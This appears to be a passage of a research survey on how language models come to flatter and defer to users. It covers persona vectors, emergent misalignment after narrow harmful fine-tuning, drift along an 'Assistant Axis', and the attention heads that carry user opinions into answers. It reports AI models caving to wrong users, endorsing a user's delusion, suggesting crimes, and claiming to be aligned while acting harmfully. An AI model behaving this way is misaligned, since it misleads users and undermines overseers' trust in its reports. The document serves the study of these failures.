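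This persona hypothesis can be written as a weighted sum. Let $P(c \mid x)$ be the weight the model gives to character *c* on prompt *x*, and let $T_c(x)$ be the score the judge would give, on average, to that character's replies. Then

$$T = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_c P(c \mid x)\, T_c(x)\right]$$

Suppose a model gives 95% of the weight to a careful helper and 5% to a flatterer. The helper caves to mistaken users 10% of the time and praises bad work 20% of the time, while the flatterer does so 90% and 100% of the time. Overall, the model caves 14% of the time and praises bad work 24% of the time. If training raises the flatterer's weight to 50%, those rates rise to 50% and 60%, although neither character has changed. The weighting of characters can't be the only variable, since researchers have steered agreement and praise separately, but it could explain why the two so often rise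 together.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers, gives the fullest statement of the hypothesis. It claims that during pre-training, as a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, it learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. It also claims that post-training, which turns this predictor into a product, then refines one character, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with the Assistant, so its traits largely determine what they see.

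The account predicts that training on an example makes the Assistant more like whatever character would have given that answer to that prompt. In the strictest version, training works like Bayesian updating. Suppose the model gives 99% of the weight to a competent programmer, who leaves a security hole in 1% of programs, and 1% to a malicious one, who leaves a hole in half of them. After training on one insecure program, the malicious programmer's weight is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0099), or about 34%. After a second, it is about 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have supplied it, and the weights would barely have moved.

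Experiments fit this pattern. Other researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code. Marks and colleagues also point to features for sycophancy and sarcasm that are active when people in pre-training text show those traits. When researchers inject these features, the Assistant behaves the same way. Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features learned later, which would make the evidence look more favourable than it is.

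They doubt the strictest version, partly because of a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had to continue a user's message about a coin toss that would decide between a probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. It continued with "heads", which selected the probability problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the model before post-training typically split its predictions about evenly, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines.

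Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. They raise the possibility that a model trained to keep users engaged might learn a simple mechanism that selects whichever character appeals to the current user. It could then present a sincere believer to one user and a sincere sceptic to another. The model as a whole would agree with everyone, even though no character would be a flatterer. In the formula above, the sycophancy would come from $P(c \mid x)$, so a researcher who studied only the characters' traits would miss it.

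### From a trait description to a vector

Testing the hypothesis requires a way to measure traits inside a model. A common tool is the persona vector, which later papers credit to Runjin Chen and colleagues. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure, as does *Neural Transparency* (2025), which describes an interface for chatbot designers.

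1. Describe the trait in words, and write pairs of system prompts (standing instructions to the model), one asking for the trait and one asking for its opposite.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of instruction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five phrasings of each instruction.
3. Have a judge score every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and discard answers that did not follow the instruction. *Neural Transparency* kept answers above 50 for the trait and below 50 for its opposite.
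4. Average the residual stream at one layer over all the tokens of each remaining answer, then over the answers in each group, and subtract one group's average from the other's.
5. Read the trait in new text by measuring how far the activations lie along this vector, or steer the model by adding a multiple of it.

For steering, Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale the vector to the model's typical activation length, μ:

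$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

With *c* = 0.1, for example, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation, which makes strengths comparable between models.

The last two steps use a difference in means and steering as before, but the contrast is between whole answers instead of single letters, so length and tone can again contaminate the vector. The vector also depends on which kinds of sycophancy the questions bring out. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted their sycophantic answers by the categories of the ELEPHANT benchmark, few of the answers validated the user's emotions, so their sycophancy vector is probably not very informative about that kind of flattery.

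Their main finding is that these directions form early in pre-training. They could extract persona vectors from the open model OLMo-3-7B after only 0.22% of pre-training, and vectors from early in pre-training still steered the finished, post-trained model. This supports the claim that post-training draws on characters the model already represents. But a model may be able to represent a sycophantic character long before it behaves like one by default, since the open models described earlier rarely dropped a correct answer under pressure before post-training.

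The steering effects were also uneven. In one test, the vector for "evil" raised the average score from 1.5 to 12.7 out of 100, but the change had a standard deviation of 26.5 across answers. Most answers probably changed little and a few changed a lot.

Despite its name, a persona vector usually represents a trait, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that researchers use "persona", "trait", "character" and "role" interchangeably. Finding vectors for several traits doesn't show that a character links them. *PERSONA* (2026) found that vectors for personality traits were roughly perpendicular, and that adding them together combined the traits. This result is compatible with the hypothesis, because a character can be a combination of traits. If two traits lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), a shift of (1, 1) raises both. Someone would still have to show that models move along such a combination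 by themselves.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case in which many tendencies do change together. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further) on a small dataset of code with hidden security flaws. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They built datasets of 6,000 requests each in areas such as health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each request had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Training on wrong answers in any of the areas, but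 not on correct ones, led to broad misalignment, which they defined as malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and compared how active each of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features was before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most on the test questions, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text and to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that tell the model to play a role. Most of the others involve sarcasm or fiction, including one for satirical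 bad advice.

Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is better evidence than steering usually provides, because Wang and colleagues showed both that moving along the feature's direction changes behaviour and that fine-tuning moves the model along it. The steering experiments in the previous section did not show both. The size of the increase in the feature's activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. They did not calculate how much of the misbehaviour this increase accounts for, and the subtraction experiment doesn't measure it, because subtracting a feature can push its activation below the normal level.

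One proposed explanation is that a model learning to give bad advice can lower its training error by becoming the kind of character who gives it, and such a character also misbehaves in other ways. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models, after being rewarded for wrong answers, mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

However, a single villainous persona doesn't explain all the results. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Each fine-tuning dataset led to a different mixture of misbehaviour, and none of the mixtures matched the effect of any one feature. The toxic persona feature's activity also doesn't translate directly into behaviour, since it rose when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

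A persona seems to better explain why a model trained on insecure code misbehaves on other topics than why it writes insecure code. Retraining such a model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its broad misalignment to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

The finding holds in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared features before and after harmful fine-tuning in four open models. Features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm became more active, and features for the assistant's identity became less so. Steering aligned models with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found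 many stories about villains and domination.

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning a model on harmful data gives it a coherent character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data and asked the resulting models to describe themselves. Some behaved harmfully and said so, while others behaved just as harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems. Defenders of the persona hypothesis can answer that a dishonest character would also claim to be aligned. But they need to specify the character first and then use it to predict something new, because a character chosen after seeing the behaviour can be made to fit any combination of traits.

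A rival explanation is that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a test that could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to answer personality questionnaires in many different roles as it did before. If the Assistant still became harmful, the damage would not be necessary for harmful behavior to emerge.

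*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses another study, in which training data written in a character's voice produced stronger and more transferable misalignment than data that was simply wrong. The paper objects that the study's only evidence about the model's internals was projections onto persona vectors, with no steering or ablation. This objection doesn't undermine the behavioural comparison, but that comparison doesn't identify the mechanism.

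### The Assistant Axis

Emergent misalignment requires someone to retrain the model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's character also changes during an ordinary conversation. They used three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and 275 roles, including consultants, jesters and ghosts. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five instructions. A judge removed the answers that did not express the role, and the researchers averaged the model's activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.

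The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component had nearly the same meaning in all three models. Roles such as evaluator and reviewer were at one end, bards and ghosts were at the other, and the default Assistant was close to the evaluator end. They define the Assistant Axis more simply, as the model's average activation when it answers as itself minus the average over all the roles it fully adopted. At the middle layer, this axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component.

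Steering towards the Assistant end made the models more resistant to jailbreaks that assign them a harmful role. Steering away made them more likely to adopt another identity, often a human one in Qwen and Llama but rarely in Gemma. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that it was a language model if unsteered, but claimed to have been born in São Paulo if steered away. Steering further away often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

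To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Activations stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing tasks but moved away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The wording of the user's latest message predicted fairly well where the next reply would lie (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but it poorly predicted the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Much of the drift may therefore follow the conversation as it becomes more emotional or strange, rather than building on its own.

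Models can drift during coding too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found that the tone and identity of some models' replies changed substantially. Summarising the earlier conversation did not reliably reverse the change. This result is compatible with Lu and colleagues' because the sessions were much longer than their conversations and the benchmark measured behaviour rather than activations.

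Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's position on the axis predicts later harm. The first turn assigned a role and asked a harmless question, and the second made a harmful request. The further the first reply lay from the Assistant, the more often the model complied with the harmful request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position on the axis accounts for between 15% and 27% of the variation in harm. The share isn't higher partly because the axis measures how far the model has moved from its default character but gives little information about which character it has become. For example, "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the Assistant.

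To limit drift, the researchers used activation capping. If *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value they allow, each activation becomes

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

With τ = 5, an activation that measures 8 along the axis stays at 8, and one that measures 2 moves up to 5. Ordinary steering would move both. The researchers capped eight layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, and set τ at about the Assistant's usual value. Harmful responses to role-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose these settings by comparing many on the same kinds of test, so the figures probably overstate the method's performance slightly.

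One case involves sycophancy directly. A simulated user became convinced they were awakening a conscious AI and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen, by then far from the Assistant end, replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, the model hedged instead of encouraging the delusion.

This suggests that drift can cause severe sycophancy, but it is one conversation, and Lu and colleagues did not measure how capping affects sycophancy in general. Everyday agreement could well behave differently, because it often occurs while the model is acting as an ordinary assistant. Models that had not been post-trained described themselves more often as friendly, kind and helpful when the researchers steered them towards the Assistant end. Keeping a model close to that character might not reduce mild flattery, and might even increase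 it.

### An audit of 53 traits

Most research on persona vectors covers a handful of traits. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (July 2026) audited 53 traits, covering therapists' behaviour, general personality, primary teaching and work as an autonomous agent. They built a vector for each trait in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and steered the models with it at several layers and strengths. A judge scored the replies from 0 to 100.

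They call a trait natural if its average score without steering is at least 70 and the strongest steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait is steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points. It is intractable if it starts below 70 and gains less, or if the model won't produce the examples needed to build a vector. The table lists "evil" as intractable for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to produce examples.

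| Domain | Qwen3-8B: natural | Steerable | Intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist (17) | 6 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| General (19) | 3 | 16 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Primary teaching (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent (9) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Sycophancy, hallucination and sarcasm were steerable in both models. Patience, gentleness and every trait in the agent group, such as resourcefulness, were natural. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the therapist traits as desirable. Six of these were natural in both models, and all ten undesirable traits were steerable in at least one. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models express by default what training encouraged, and that steering mainly brings out departures from it.

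The definitions produce part of this pattern. A trait that starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points, so steering will seem to have little effect on strongly expressed traits, whatever happens inside the model. Subtracting the vectors would have shown whether the natural traits depend on them, but the study did not do this systematically. Averaging also hides some successes. With five layers, a vector that adds 45 points at one layer and nothing at the others has an average gain of 9, which is below the threshold.

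The score without steering is also averaged over prompts, so a steerable trait may be one the model rarely shows or one it shows strongly in a few situations.

The direction can exist even in cases labelled "intractable". For gpt-oss-20b, Zeng and colleagues extracted an "evil" vector from a version that a third party had fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original model. The average score reached 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4. Such a wide spread means that most replies were either very evil or hardly evil at all. In some of the lower-scoring replies, the model's written reasoning started towards harmful content and then returned to its safety policy.

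They also steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of general traits. Both traits appeared in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both dropped by more than 20 points in 40. All 40 of these failures involved two steerable traits. This counts against the simple addition that *PERSONA* reports, although the failures may just be because two full-strength vectors disrupt the model more than one. The persona hypothesis would predict more specifically that traits combine well when one person could plausibly have both, and sorting the pairs that way would be a useful test.

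### The same trait under different personas

The studies so far mostly extract a trait's vector from the model in its default persona, with no instruction except to show the trait. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extracted trait vectors again after telling the model to adopt various personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness differed depending on the persona. These differences were consistent across traits and personas, and they corresponded to differences in how well probes worked and in the effects of steering.

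Suppose that, for the default assistant, unassertive replies average (0, 0) and assertive ones average (2, 0). A probe that checks whether the first number exceeds 1 separates them perfectly. Under another persona, assertive replies might average (0.8, 1.8). These are about as far from the unassertive replies as before, but the probe misses them, and adding (2, 0) pushes the model in a direction that means something else. A researcher who tested the probe only on the default assistant would not notice the problem. This is a serious weakness because people most want to monitor a model when it has left its usual character.

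Changing the language has a similar effect. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built vectors for the assistant character in several languages. Their cosine similarity with the English vector averaged 0.918 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.713 for those with little. Vectors in the second group were half as long, so random error would change their direction more, and the true difference may be smaller.

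A vector can still be useful when its direction differs from another's. The earliest persona vectors in OLMo-3-7B had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors at the end of pre-training, but they still steered the model. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, also found that personas share a good deal. They trained a probe on the choices Gemma-3-27B made between pairs of tasks as the default assistant, then used the probe's direction to steer the model in six other personas. This raised the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to about 95% on average.

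In open-ended behaviour, the same direction seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian more contrarian, but it did not measurably change how evil the default assistant was. The probe's scores also depended on the persona. Harmless tasks scored 4.52 points higher than harmful ones for the assistant, but 1.15 points lower for the evil persona. The direction seems to represent something like "good by the current character's standards", so predicting its effect on harm requires knowing the character.

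Defenders of the persona hypothesis can reply that the persona is part of the explanation. If the persona matters, they would expect a vector to work differently for different personas. On this view, a full account of a trait includes which persona is active, how the trait is represented for that persona, and how often each persona occurs in the prompt distribution.

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that when users assigned Gemma-3-4B a role, such as a janitor or a dog, the model kept a core of features associated with the Assistant and added others in later layers. Characters in stories the model wrote lacked this core. If this holds generally, an assistant vector should carry over better to a role the model plays than to a character it only narrates. However, Danilov and colleagues discarded features that were about equally active in every setting,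 which makes story characters look more separate from the Assistant than they are.

A separate vector for every combination of the 275 roles and 240 traits that Lu and colleagues used would mean 66,000 vectors. These would list how traits differ across personas without explaining the differences. An explanation would need a rule that predicts how a persona changes a trait's vector. The consistency in the ICML study suggests that such a rule may exist.

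Researchers also have to identify the persona independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain. Saying that a model flattered a user because it was in a flattering persona explains nothing if the flattery is the only evidence for the persona. Lu and colleagues avoided this circularity in their two-turn test by measuring the model's position on one question and its behaviour on another. These studies include no comparable test for sycophancy.

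Even a well-measured persona leaves much of sycophancy unexplained. A model may answer a set of short factual questions as the default Assistant, yet give in to the user on the ones about health but not on the ones about history. If the persona stays the same, it can't account for that difference, so the cause must lie in how the model processes the particular question and the user's claim about it.

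## Which parts of a model carry a user's opinion into its answer?

When a user writes "I believe the answer is (B)", the opinion occupies a few tokens, while the model produces its answer at the last token. In a transformer, only attention heads move information between tokens, so some of them must carry the opinion to the last token. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, published by Sixing Chen and colleagues in September 2026, looks for those heads in three open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had linked some heads to sycophantic agreement, but had rarely separated heads that carry the opinion from heads that output the answer.

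### Three versions of one question

The study uses four-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering from the knowledge test MMLU. It leaves out subjects such as mathematics because a model probably does multi-step calculations differently from how it recalls facts. Each question comes in three versions.

The plain prompt contains only the question and its options. In the paper's example, the right answer is (D), helium, and the model gives it. The opinion-stating prompt adds the user's belief that the answer is (B), hydrogen, and the model switches to (B). The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion but swaps the letters of these two options, so that helium becomes (B). The model again answers (B), which is now correct. Every prompt ends with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the answer.

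The output changes from (D) to (B) in both altered versions of the prompt, but only one version contains an opinion. A component that finds an option and outputs its letter should matter for both changes, while a component that handles the opinion should matter only when the prompt contains one. A researcher who compared only the plain and opinion-stating prompts would find both kinds of component and could not tell them apart.

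The researchers patch activations from the plain run into each of the other two. They record the residual stream at the last token at some layer *l*, then insert it at the same place while the model processes the altered prompt. Let Δ be the logit of the plain answer minus the logit of the changed answer. The normalised logit difference is

$$\bar{\Delta}(l) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}$$

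A value of 0 means the patch made no difference, so the last token at that layer does not yet hold whatever changes the answer. A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the original preference. Suppose Δ is 5 on the plain prompt, −3 with the opinion and 1 after patching. The value is then (1 + 3)/(5 + 3) = 0.5. The patch undid only half of the shift, but that was enough to put the right answer ahead again.

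### Opinion heads and retrieval heads

In Llama, patching into the label-swapped prompt had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17, so the model retrieves its answer from layer 17 onwards. Patching into the opinion-stating prompt began to have an effect at about layer 12, so some information about the opinion reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves its answer. Patching before layer 12 doesn't help, because the opinion is still present at its own tokens and later heads copy it to the last token.

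The logit lens, a popular technique, misses this early stage. It takes activations from a middle layer and applies the model's final step, which turns activations into word scores. It can detect an answer only in the form the model uses for output, so on Llama it showed no clear preference among the four options until after layer 16, whether or not the user gave an opinion.

The researchers then patched the output of one head at a time. From layer 17 on, the heads that mattered for one altered prompt also mattered for the other (a correlation of 0.85). They call these answer retrieval heads. Before layer 17, a few heads had a large effect on the opinion-stating prompt, but those effects correlated only weakly with their effects on the label-swapped prompt (0.26). They call these opinion heads.

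The low correlation is weak evidence that the two groups of heads have different functions, since early heads hardly affect the label-swapped prompt and so leave little variation to correlate. Probes give better evidence. On opinion-stating prompts, probes could decode the user's answer from the opinion heads' output, but decoded the correct answer poorly. Probes on the retrieval heads could decode whichever answer the model was about to give.

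Patching four opinion heads in Llama cut the share of prompts on which the model caved from 100% to 13.5%. The share starts at 100% because the study keeps only prompts on which the model caves. Ablation is a cruder test because it sets a head's whole output to zero, including any part unrelated to opinions. Ablating a single head raised accuracy on prompts that state an opinion from zero to as much as 44%, and no single ablation lowered accuracy on plain prompts by more than 6 points. Ablating a small set of heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement, also with little loss of accuracy on plain prompts.

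The other two models go through the same stages in the same order, but they spread the opinion over more heads.

| Model | First layer of answer retrieval | Caving left after patching the top opinion heads | Largest gain from ablating one head (points) | Largest loss on plain prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 | 4.9 |
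| Gemma-2-9B | 28 | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8 | 5.3 |

Accuracy on plain prompts is a narrow measure of the cost, because those prompts contain no claim that the model ought to accept. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, used a broader one. They zeroed 1,000 weights, out of billions, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and chose those weights using only examples of caving and of ordinary behaviour to preserve. Sycophancy fell and general ability held up. But the models also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools, including when their first answer was wrong. When the researchers repeated the selection using claims from reliable sources and no user opinions, about a third of the chosen weights were the same. (Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%.)

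The opinion heads may therefore carry any claim in the prompt, whoever makes it. Shapira and colleagues did not test those heads, and their examples of caving included both users who named an answer and users who only expressed doubt, so we can't tell from their result whether this is true. A direct test would be to ablate the opinion heads and then show the model a correct statement from a textbook.

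### Different ways of stating an opinion

To test whether the opinion heads found with lettered options simply copy a letter, Chen and colleagues repeated the head-by-head patching in Llama with three other kinds of prompt. The first used trivia questions with free-form answers. In the second, the model answered correctly, and the user then rejected the answer and proposed another. In the third, the user described an option without using any of its words, such as calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". The early heads' effects correlated with those in the original test at 0.85, 0.73 and 0.86 respectively, and eight of the ten strongest heads were the same each time. None of the ten was an induction head, a common type that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came next.

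An opinion head could carry the answer itself ("hydrogen") or only a reference to it ("the option the user named"). To test this, the researchers took a head's output from one trivia question and patched it into an unrelated one. A reference should have little effect in a prompt that doesn't contain the thing it refers to. Patching retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely. Patching opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect, which favours the reference account. On multiple-choice questions, the ten strongest heads in each group had average effects of about the same size (0.116 and 0.118), which is evidence against the alternative explanation that early heads have weaker effects on the output in general.

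In the base version of Llama, before post-training, seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same as in the finished model. Post-training raised the average effect of the finished model's top early heads from 0.051 to 0.116 but barely changed that of the late heads. It seems to have amplified a mechanism that pre-training had built, which fits the earlier finding that base models already defer to claims in the prompt.

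### "Are you sure?"

Which heads contribute to sycophancy depends partly on what the user says. When the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" without naming an alternative, Llama still abandoned 38.6% of its correct answers. But the early heads' effects correlated at only 0.27 with their effects when the user did name one, and only four of the top ten heads were the same in both cases.

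Some of the heads that contributed to caving under this bare pushback had worked against caving when the user named an answer. After the pushback, probes could still read the model's original, correct answer from several of these heads. Patching in their earlier output helped restore that answer, so the researchers infer that the heads suppress it. Suppression alone could produce a new answer. If the four options have logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the heads lower the first by 3, the second option becomes the highest even though no one suggested it.

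Mistral also used largely different heads for bare pushback. Gemma abandoned its answer on only 0.8% of the questions it could answer correctly, which left 12 examples, too few to analyse. The difference in heads may help explain why, in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a model's susceptibility to a stated opinion hardly predicted its susceptibility to being questioned. It also suggests that "opinion heads" explain only part of sycophantic agreement, and whether praise depends on them is a separate question.

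Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied only bare pushback in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They trained probes throughout Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B to distinguish conversations in which the model dropped a correct answer from those in which it kept it. Probes on the residual stream were up to 99.6% accurate, but steering there barely reduced caving. Steering a small set of middle-layer attention heads lowered the caving rate from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama and from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma. Steering the same heads in random directions also lowered Llama's rate, to 42.7%, so about a third of Llama's improvement may come from disturbing the heads in any direction.

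These heads attended strongly to the user's doubt and to the model's own apology, such as "You are absolutely correct to question me!" They may carry the doubt into the second answer, but Genadi and colleagues treat attention patterns as a correlation. A head that attends to an apology may instead be responding to a decision the model has already made.

### Layers, authority and the choice of comparison

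Before the opinion heads were known, Wang, Li and colleagues had located sycophancy in the later layers in *When Truth Is Overridden* (AAAI 2026). They put a wrong user opinion before each MMLU question, and the seven models they tested gave the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, including on questions the models couldn't answer anyway. Using the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the model's preferences with and without an opinion diverged at layers 16 to 19, and concluded that the opinion overrides the model's knowledge there. Chen and colleagues replicate the late divergence but interpret it as the retrieval stage, which an opinion registered earlier has already biased. Wang and colleagues also reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36% by patching activations, but at layer 32, the last one. The activation there more or less determines the answer, so the result is little evidence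 of where the opinion came in.

The same study found that stating an opinion in the first person ("I believe") raised sycophancy by 13.6% on average compared with stating it in the third person ("They believe"). Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, followed this up by steering with a learned feature for first-person framing. In the finished Gemma-2-9B, steering barely changed how often the model abandoned correct answers (from 75.5% to 76.8%), but it raised emotional validation of Reddit posters by 11 points, an effect that was absent in the base model. First-person framing may affect how much a model reassures users more than whether it keeps to correct answers.

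Studies disagree about whether a speaker's authority matters. In Wang and colleagues' test, a user's claim to be a beginner or a professor changed sycophancy by at most 4.4% in any model. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found that influence rose steeply with authority on medical questions. Llama's accuracy fell to 15% when a board-certified physician endorsed a wrong answer, but barely changed when a first-year student did. The studies' prompts differ in several ways, including whose authority they describe and where they describe it, and either difference could explain the disagreement. In the first study, users described themselves before the question, while the second attributed a hint to someone else after the answer options.

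The studies agree closely on location, though. Joswin and colleagues found that the answer the user endorsed overtakes the correct one at layer 17 in Llama and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B, the same layers where Chen and colleagues found that retrieval begins.

Joswin and colleagues also computed how a physician's hint changed the activations on each question. Adding a question's own change to its hint-free run reproduced 63% to 82% of the flipped answers. Adding the average change over all questions did no better than adding a random vector. This would be expected if the activation mostly encodes which option someone endorsed, because averaging over questions with different endorsed letters cancels that information. A difference in means can therefore miss a mechanism that operates on every question.

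*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the effect of longer persuasive passages in Llama-3 to a few attention heads, especially head 24 in layer 17. These heads copy whichever option they attend to. The passage changes a single feature at the option tokens, which moves the heads' attention to the wrong option. Chen and colleagues instead found the opinion at the last token.

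Both accounts can be right. A head's attention depends on the match between a vector computed at the last token and one computed at each earlier token, so changing either can redirect it. In these models, text affects only the tokens that follow it. The persuasive passages came before the options, so they could change the vectors computed there, but an opinion that comes after the options, as in the second-turn test, has to act through later tokens.

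*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) identified heads important for both sycophancy and lying. Silencing them in Gemma-2-2B increased sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements hardly changed (69% to 70%). This seems to contradict the other studies, but the difference comes from the prompts Pandey compared, some containing a wrong opinion and others a correct one. Because both kinds contain an opinion, the comparison cancels out whatever carries opinions in general and picks out heads that respond to the opinion being false. Silencing those heads should make a model agree more, because it removes a signal that the claim is false, whereas silencing the heads that carry the claim should make it agree less. Two researchers could therefore both report "sycophancy heads" and mean components with opposite effects.

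### When the model reasons first

The prompts in these head-level studies mostly call for an immediate answer. Reasoning models write out their working first, so a user's opinion has more chances to affect the answer. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the sentence where such a model commits to the user's mistake. Four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered science questions after conversations designed to create social pressure. Duszenko kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts.

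For each sentence in the model's reasoning, the study restarts the model 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. If 80% of the runs from before the sentence end in the right answer but only 20% of the runs from after it do, the sentence has an importance of 0.6. The study calls a sentence a sycophantic anchor if it lowers accuracy by at least 0.5. In one example, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami suggests a wrong answer about plate boundaries. The model reasons correctly for several sentences, then mentions the tsunami and begins to lean towards the user's answer.

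The study examined the position of anchors in the Llama-based model, where they were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the working. In all four models, probes detected sycophancy with only 55% to 68% accuracy at the end of the prompt, compared with 73% to 78% at the anchor. Guessing gives 50%. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up as the model writes and that the prompt does not settle it in advance.

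This is compatible with early opinion heads. The last token of the prompt may register the user's opinion whether or not the model goes on to resist it, so it would be of little use for predicting caving. The models also sampled their words at random, so no probe could have predicted the outcome perfectly. A probe applied late in the model's written reasoning may partly be detecting the words already in the text. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 75.9% on Falcon-H1R, compared with 67.2% for the probe, but on the Llama-based model it scored 76.7%, compared with 91.9% for the probe.

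### The prompts on which the model holds firm

Chen and colleagues analyse only the questions on which at least one wrong opinion leads the model to give a wrong answer. For Llama, these are about a third of the questions it otherwise answers correctly. For each question, they use the wrong opinion with the strongest effect.

Selecting only prompts on which the model caves makes sense for tracing how caving happens, since there is no caving to trace on the others. The measured drop in caving is still useful. Prompts on which the model doesn't cave add nothing to the caving rate, so an ablation that stops caving on the selected prompts also lowers the overall rate, unless it causes new caving elsewhere. How much of a trait score over mixed prompts the heads account for has to be measured separately. But the selection leaves out the comparison that would explain why the model caves on one question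 and not on another.

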